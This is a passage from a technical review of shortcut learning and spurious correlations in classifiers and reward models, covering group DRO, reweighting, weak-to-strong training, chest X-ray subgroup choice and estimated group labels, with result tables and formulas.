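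Length is only one of several possible shortcuts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one such bias shifts training pressure onto the others. Comparing performance across two groups based on length can't reveal this, because a model could do equally well on both and still score answers with bold text higher.

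*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models that take both text and images as input can learn shortcuts from the text alone and ignore the images. In one dataset, bad answers contained descriptions unrelated to the question, so a model could reject them without looking at the image. Small changes to the wording then caused the model to fail.

### Why larger models did worse in 2020

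*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* found that larger models had higher worst-group error. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that increasing model size did not hurt worst-group performance and sometimes improved it. The experiments used different losses, starting weights and ways of increasing model size.

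| Experiment | Starting point | Loss | Effect of size on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, CelebA | From scratch | Reweighted | Worse |
| 2020, Waterbirds | Fixed pretrained features, randomly expanded | Reweighted | Worse |
| Pham and colleagues, random starting weights | From scratch | ERM | No clear change |
| Pham and colleagues, pretrained | Fine-tuned | ERM | Better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, no clear change on CelebA |

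Large models fitted nearly all the training examples in both papers, so zero training error does not by itself explain the difference. Zero training error matters mainly because it cancels the effect of the group weights. In the 2020 experiments, small reweighted models couldn't fit every example, so the weights still worked, but larger models lost that benefit. ERM doesn't use group weights, so larger ERM models can't lose this benefit. The 2020 paper also found high worst-group error under ERM at every model size, which is compatible with the results of Pham and colleagues.

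Starting from a larger pretrained network also changes the features. On Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues found that a 152-layer pretrained network had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one. The larger network probably extracts more information about the birds, so if it relies on that information, it has fewer images left to memorize. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, all the models used the same pretrained features, so the larger ones could memorize more but had no better information about the birds.

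CelebA doesn't show the same benefit, perhaps because it has enough images for a network to learn hair colour without pretraining. These experiments also don't show what happens when pretrained networks of different sizes are fine-tuned with group weights until they fit every example. The weights should lose most of their effect then too, but better features might make up for it. Pham and colleagues still found that group DRO generally did better than ERM.

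The best length of training also depends on the loss. Stopping early preserves the effect of group weights, but under ERM it can leave some examples unlearned, most of them from minority groups. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when average accuracy levelled off would have missed much of this improvement.

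### When a weaker model supplies the labels

Fine-tuning normally uses labels from people, but another model can also provide them. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker teacher model learns from labelled examples, then labels new ones to train a stronger pretrained student model. The student can become more accurate than its teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines how this gain depends on the share of minority examples in the teacher's and student's training data.

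Let η_ℓ be the minority share in the teacher's labelled data, η_u the share in the student's unlabelled data, and η_t the share in the test data. In their theory, both models are linear regressions on pretrained features, and the gain is the teacher's excess squared error minus the student's. If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and unlabelled data is plentiful, the gain is proportional to

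$$k+D\left[(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2-(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\right]$$

Here *k* is the number of group features in the teacher's representation, and *D* measures how far apart the groups are relative to the noise in those features.

Balancing the unlabelled data can hurt because of the second square. A regression's expected error is smallest near the average of its training data and grows with distance from it. The student in this case can't reproduce how the teacher's errors vary with the group features, so it learns the average of those errors over the unlabelled data. That average error is smallest when the unlabelled data have the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data.

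Suppose that 5% of the teacher's examples are from the minority and the test data are balanced. The student's gain over the teacher is *k* + 0.20*D* if the unlabelled data also contain 5% minority examples, but only *k* if they are balanced. If the teacher's examples are balanced instead, the gain is *k* with balanced unlabelled data and *k* − 0.20*D* with 5% minority examples. In the latter case, the student does worse than its teacher when 0.20*D* exceeds *k*.

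This theory leaves out some of what happens in Waterbirds. In the theory, the group doesn't help predict the label, and the teacher has more examples than effective features, so it can't memorize every example. The theory therefore describes errors caused by a mismatch between datasets, not by a shortcut that replaces the core feature.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on real images with ten pairs of pretrained vision models, training only a new last layer in each. Besides Waterbirds, they used BFFHQ, where age is linked to gender, and BG-COCO, where cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. They raised the minority share in the unlabelled data while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The table shows the number of pairs in which the gain in worst-group accuracy changed as the theory predicts.

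| Dataset | Balanced teacher, gain rises | Skewed teacher, gain falls |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With a skewed teacher, the average gain was positive when the unlabelled data had the original minority share, but it shrank as the data became more balanced. On a fourth dataset, ImageNet-9, which has no clearly defined worst group, the gain in average accuracy fell in nine of ten pairs. The pairs share five models, so they are not independent tests, but the effect is not limited to one dataset. This is probably because a teacher trained on few minority examples mislabels many of the minority examples in the unlabelled data, and a more balanced set contains more of these mistakes.

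Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. They also replace the usual loss with (1 − *p^q*)/*q*, where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label. For *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.7, this loss is 1.4, compared with 4.6 for the usual one, so a wrong label from the teacher has less influence.

When the teacher was skewed and the unlabelled data were balanced, the examples classified most confidently came almost entirely from the majority groups. Retraining on them still improved worst-group accuracy relative to the first student, by an average of 32% on Waterbirds but only about 4% on BFFHQ and BG-COCO.

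## When do correct labels describe the wrong groups?

The groups in Waterbirds are useful because the people who built the dataset also chose the shortcut. A developer with other data has to guess which attribute matters, often from those already recorded, such as age or sex. Every label can then be correct even though the groups have little to do with why the classifier fails.

### A gap between the sexes with another cause

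*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) begins with a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than for the other. Researchers rebalanced the sexes in the training data and altered sex-specific regions of the images, but the gap remained. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease, appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. Balancing the test data for these objects made the model equally accurate for both sexes.

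Alloula and colleagues reproduced this situation by building datasets with two classes and two binary attributes. In the chest X-ray version, the classifier must detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The shortcut is whether the patient has a pacemaker, and the other attribute is sex. In the training data, pacemaker status matches the class in 95% of images from one sex and 80% of images from the other. In the test data, all eight combinations of class, sex and pacemaker status are equally common.

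Suppose a classifier used only the pacemaker. On data like the training set, it would be 95% accurate for one sex and 80% for the other, but 87.5% accurate both for patients with a pacemaker and for those without. A developer who compared groups would find a 15-point gap between the sexes but no gap by pacemaker status, even though the classifier's use of the pacemaker caused the gap between the sexes.

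The trained network behaved similarly. On validation images with the training proportions, its accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and by 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. On the balanced test images, the gap between the sexes shrank to 5.2 points, while the pacemaker gap grew to 22.0. Overall accuracy fell from 89.8% to 65.9%.

### What each grouping can correct

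Alloula and colleagues then trained networks with group DRO and with resampling, which draws each group equally often. They varied the groups that each method used, and repeated the experiment with handwritten digits, CelebA and online comments. The table shows averages over the four datasets and both methods, and uses the names of the X-ray attributes for their equivalents in the other datasets. Accuracy is for the sex with the lower accuracy, or the equivalent group in the other datasets.

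| Groups used in training | Distance from balanced data | Accuracy, worse sex | Gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 0.527 | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Sex | 0.527 | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and class | 0.527 | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker | 0.527 | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and class | 0.113 | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, class and sex | 0.000 | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

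Grouping by sex did not help the sex with lower accuracy, while grouping by pacemaker and class raised that accuracy by about seven points. The small losses in the table could be due to chance, since the standard deviations are around two points. But across all four datasets and two further methods, grouping by sex alone lowered the AUROC in 10 of 16 experiments. A hospital that wants equal accuracy for men and women should therefore still measure accuracy by sex, but it may need other groups for training.

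The distance column helps to explain the results. Weights can change how much each group counts, but they can't change the mix of examples inside it. The sexes were already equally common, so giving them equal weight changed nothing. If *p_j* is the share of combination *j* after the best possible weighting, the distance is

$$D=\frac18\sum_{j=1}^{8}\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the balanced test data and the weighted training data. (The formula in the paper has the two distributions in the opposite order, but its figures match this version.)

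Groupings with a smaller distance gave a higher AUROC, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value. But nearly all the groupings have a distance of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between groupings that combine the shortcut with the class and groupings that don't. Calculating the distance also requires knowing the shortcut and the proportions in the test data, and developers rarely know both.

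A shortcut can remain within subgroups even after balancing by the right pair of attributes. Balancing by pacemaker and class makes the pacemaker uninformative overall, but not within each sex. In the weighted data, pacemaker status matches the class in 73% of images from one sex and 36% from the other. Balancing all eight combinations of sex, pacemaker and class brings both figures to 50%. Alloula and colleagues attribute the problem to a new correlation between sex and class, but by their own numbers the weighted data have the same mix of sexes in both classes.

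Using all eight groups worked badly when the groups served only to choose a model. The method was "just train twice", which trains one network and then another with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. On the chest X-rays, the chosen model had a test AUROC of 0.791 whether the groups were based on sex or on pacemaker and class. With all eight groups, the AUROC was 0.682, below the 0.740 for ERM. The rarest combinations each make up 1.25% of the skewed data, at most about 40 of the 3,225 images, and only some of those can be in the validation set. Accuracy on such small groups was probably too noisy to guide the choice.

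### How finely to divide the data

Each added binary attribute can double the number of groups. Two classes and ten binary attributes make 2,048 possible groups, so the Waterbirds training set would average 2.3 images per group.

Alloula and colleagues found that splitting every group at random into two made little difference. It also didn't matter whether they grouped online comments by any mention of gender or by which gender was mentioned. They conclude that finer groups are unlikely to do harm. This is plausible for large groups, but their random splits preserved the balance between groups, whereas real attributes often divide a group unevenly.

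If a new attribute splits the 56 waterbirds on land into two groups of 28, and none of the eight resulting groups is smaller, subsampling keeps 8 × 28 = 224 images, as many as before. If the split is 50 and 6, it keeps at most 48. Resampling would draw those six images, combined, as often as all the images in the largest group, which encourages the network to memorize them. An equal split can also reduce accuracy if the two halves have little in common. In the earlier task with 512 inputs, a classifier has an error of 19.8% when trained on 28 examples and 13.5% when trained on 56.

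A coarse group can hide a subgroup on which the classifier does badly. A group with 90% accuracy could consist of nine tenths with 95% and one tenth with 45%. Sohoni and colleagues found this problem in the skin lesion data, where the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.957 on all images. The AUROC fell to 0.922 when the benign images were limited to those without a coloured patch, and to 0.875 when they were limited to patch-free lesions that had needed a biopsy. Someone who had only the patch labels would have found the first drop but missed the second. They warn that a single decision threshold chosen on all the images would not perform as intended on the harder lesions.

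### Combinations with no examples

With enough attributes, some groups will be empty by chance. A combination that occurs once in 4,795 images on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set the size of Waterbirds. Other groups, such as malignant lesions with a patch in the ISIC archive, are empty because of how people collected the data.

Reweighting can't help a group with no training examples because there is no loss to multiply. Balancing the other groups doesn't remove the shortcut either. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of benign lesions with a patch, benign lesions without one and malignant lesions without one. Half of the lesions without a patch are malignant, but every lesion with a patch is still benign, so the best predictor on these data still uses the patch.

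Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that group DRO and last-layer retraining both need examples from every group. If a group has none, a developer has to supply the missing information another way. Model patching does this by requiring the classifier to give the same diagnosis with and without a bandage. Delzer and Bender test a similar approach, counterfactual knowledge distillation, which changes each image until the network's prediction flips. An expert then decides whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label. This can fill an empty group if the edits are realistic and the expert is right.

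An empty group doesn't always matter. One chest X-ray dataset for detecting collapsed lungs has no known images of people who have a chest drain but not the condition. A drain is a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so patients who have one have usually been diagnosed already. Sohoni and colleagues point out that patients without a drain are the clinically important group. The developer can measure and improve accuracy for them without examples from the empty group.

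### Inherent hardness

Some errors remain even when the groups are well chosen and contain plenty of examples. In symbols, the inherent hardness of Sohoni and colleagues, the lowest worst-group error within any classifier's reach, is

$$H=\min_f\ \max_g\ \mathrm{Err}_g(f)$$

This expression does not depend on the groups' shares of the training data, so balancing the groups can't change what the best classifier achieves, though it can lead training to a different classifier.

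A simple bound shows where the limit comes from. Let *g* and *h* be groups from the two different classes, and let TV be the total variation distance between their inputs. For every classifier,

$$\mathrm{Err}_g(f)+\mathrm{Err}_h(f)\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_g,P_h)$$

If the distance between the two groups is 0.6, their error rates add up to at least 40%, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. Giving one group more weight may reduce its error rate, but only by increasing the other group's. Only more information about each case can lower this 40% minimum.

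The biopsied skin lesions may be an example. If the network's scores for malignant and benign lesions follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.875 means that a threshold with equal error rates for both would misclassify about 21% of each. A threshold that catches 95% of malignant lesions would also flag about half of the benign ones. These limits apply to that network, and another might rank the images better. Training with true group labels did not raise the AUROC, which suggests that balancing the groups won't solve the problem but doesn't prove that the limit is inherent.

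Wrong class labels can make a group look harder than it is. Delzer and Bender note that the labels in CelebA are known to be inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate. If 1% of the 66,874 men labeled not blond were labeled blond instead, about 669 images would join the 1,387 now in the group of blond men. A perfect classifier would then appear to be wrong on about a third of the enlarged group.

### When the attribute should count

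Group DRO treats high-loss groups the same way whatever causes the loss. But the right remedy depends on whether the attribute misleads the classifier or the group is simply under-represented.

FMOW is a dataset of satellite images labelled with 62 types of building or land use. Its groups are defined by world region alone, not by region and class. Europe has 34,816 training images, Africa 1,582 and Oceania 1,641. Region can be useful for classification, since schools or farms may look different in different places, and removing all information about it could lower accuracy. The problem is that the classifier has too few examples from Africa and Oceania to learn what each type looks like there.

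Balancing the regions has had mixed results. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training is about 31% accurate in its worst region, and sampling each region equally often during training does not change this. Retraining the last layer on region-balanced validation images raises it to about 42%. Some of that gain may come from the additional images, because the validation set has 803 from Africa and 693 from Oceania that were not in the training set.

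Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in their 2023 paper *Change is Hard*, distinguish four types of subpopulation shift, meaning differences between the mix of groups in training and in testing:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute predicts the class in the training data but not in the test data.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are much rarer than others in the training data.
- **Class imbalance:** some classes are much rarer than others in the training data.
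- **Attribute generalization:** the test data contain attribute values that are missing from the training data.

They compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that the methods improved worst-group accuracy over ERM mainly for spurious correlations and class imbalance, with little or no gain for the other two types. This fits the fact that retraining the last layer can remove reliance on a background or shift a decision boundary, but can't add features that the network never learned for a rare region.

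Real datasets often combine several types of problem. Waterbirds has a spurious correlation, and landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. A method that raises worst-group accuracy there may have corrected either problem.

### When the group labels are estimates

Most datasets have no group labels for the shortcut, so someone has to add them by hand or estimate them. Delzer and Bender tested how much worse estimated labels work than true ones when minority groups are very small. In most of their datasets, each minority group had only eight training images and two validation images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM, then tried to correct it with either true or estimated group labels.

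They estimated the labels with spectral relevance analysis. This method makes a heatmap for each image, showing how much each part of the image contributed to the network's prediction, and then clusters the heatmaps. A person inspects the clusters and decides which reflect the shortcut.

The worst estimates were for a version of CelebA in which the task was to recognise smiling and the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark. Among 500 faces that were not smiling, 490 had a faint watermark and 10 had a bold one. The method assigned 30 images to the bold group, but only 6 of them (20%) belonged there, even though 94.4% of the labels across the whole class were correct.

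This is a general problem with rare groups. If the group makes up a share π of its class, and each label is wrong with probability ε, the proportion of images assigned to the group that really belong to it is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi+\varepsilon\,(1-\pi)}$$

If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong and the minority group makes up 2% of the examples, only 28% of the examples labelled as minority belong to that group. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of waterbirds, so at the same error rate, only half of the images labelled as waterbirds on land would be labelled correctly.

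Impure groups can still help, but the correction is weaker. Giving the two estimated groups of non-smiling faces equal weight would raise the true minority's share of the class's total weight from 2% to about 10%, far below the intended 50%.

Alloula and colleagues found label errors less harmful. Performance declined once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but even with 50% noise, the sex with the lower accuracy averaged 74.1%, compared with 70.5% for ERM. However, their analysis assumes that wrong labels are distributed in proportion to group size, so few examples are wrongly assigned to a small group. Under that assumption, if a group made up 6.25% of the data, about 53% of the examples given its label would still belong to it at the highest noise level. Estimated labels can be much less accurate for a small group, because even a low error rate in a large group can assign it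 more wrong examples than it has real members.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy for the five datasets on which Delzer and Bender could compare the two kinds of label. In the Squares datasets, the class is the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the tissue slides, the shortcut is the colour cast, which differs between hospitals. In the ovarian follicle images, it is size.

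| Dataset | Before correction | New last layer, true / estimated labels | Group DRO, true / estimated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | 1.8% | 4.8% / 5.0% | 50.3% / 49.0% |
| Squares, one minority group | 12.0% | 50.0% / 45.2% | 58.8% / 56.0% |
| Smiling | 7.3% | 34.1% / 18.8% | 4.8% / 40.8% |
| Tissue slides | 42.1% | 60.5% / 57.5% | 75.6% / 38.6% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% / 66.7% | 66.7% / 59.3% |

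Estimated labels gave lower accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons. On Smiling, however, group DRO did far better with the poor estimated labels than with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to unreliable model selection. With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so even correct labels help little in choosing between models.

The comparison probably understates the harm from estimating labels, because the table omits four of the nine dataset versions, for which Delzer and Bender could not obtain usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they outlined clusters by hand, knowing which shortcut to look for. In one version of CelebA, the images grouped by background colour instead of gender, and in the tissue slides, some clusters reflected a black bar across the image. These clusters may correspond to real shortcuts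 that the official group labels do not record.

Estimated groups can also hide how badly a classifier fails. Sohoni and colleagues measured ERM's accuracy on their worst cluster in Waterbirds as 76.8%, while its true worst-group accuracy was 63.3%. In CelebA, the figures were 56.7% and 40.3%. An impure cluster includes many examples from easier groups, which raise its average accuracy.

Results that assume perfect labels therefore show what a method can do once someone has identified the right attribute and recorded it correctly. They don't account for the effort or errors involved in doing so. True labels aren't a strict upper limit either, since noisy validation can favour a worse set of labels. A fair test for use outside benchmarks would require estimating the groups without knowing the shortcut, using those estimates for both training and model selection, and keeping the true labels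 for a large final test set.
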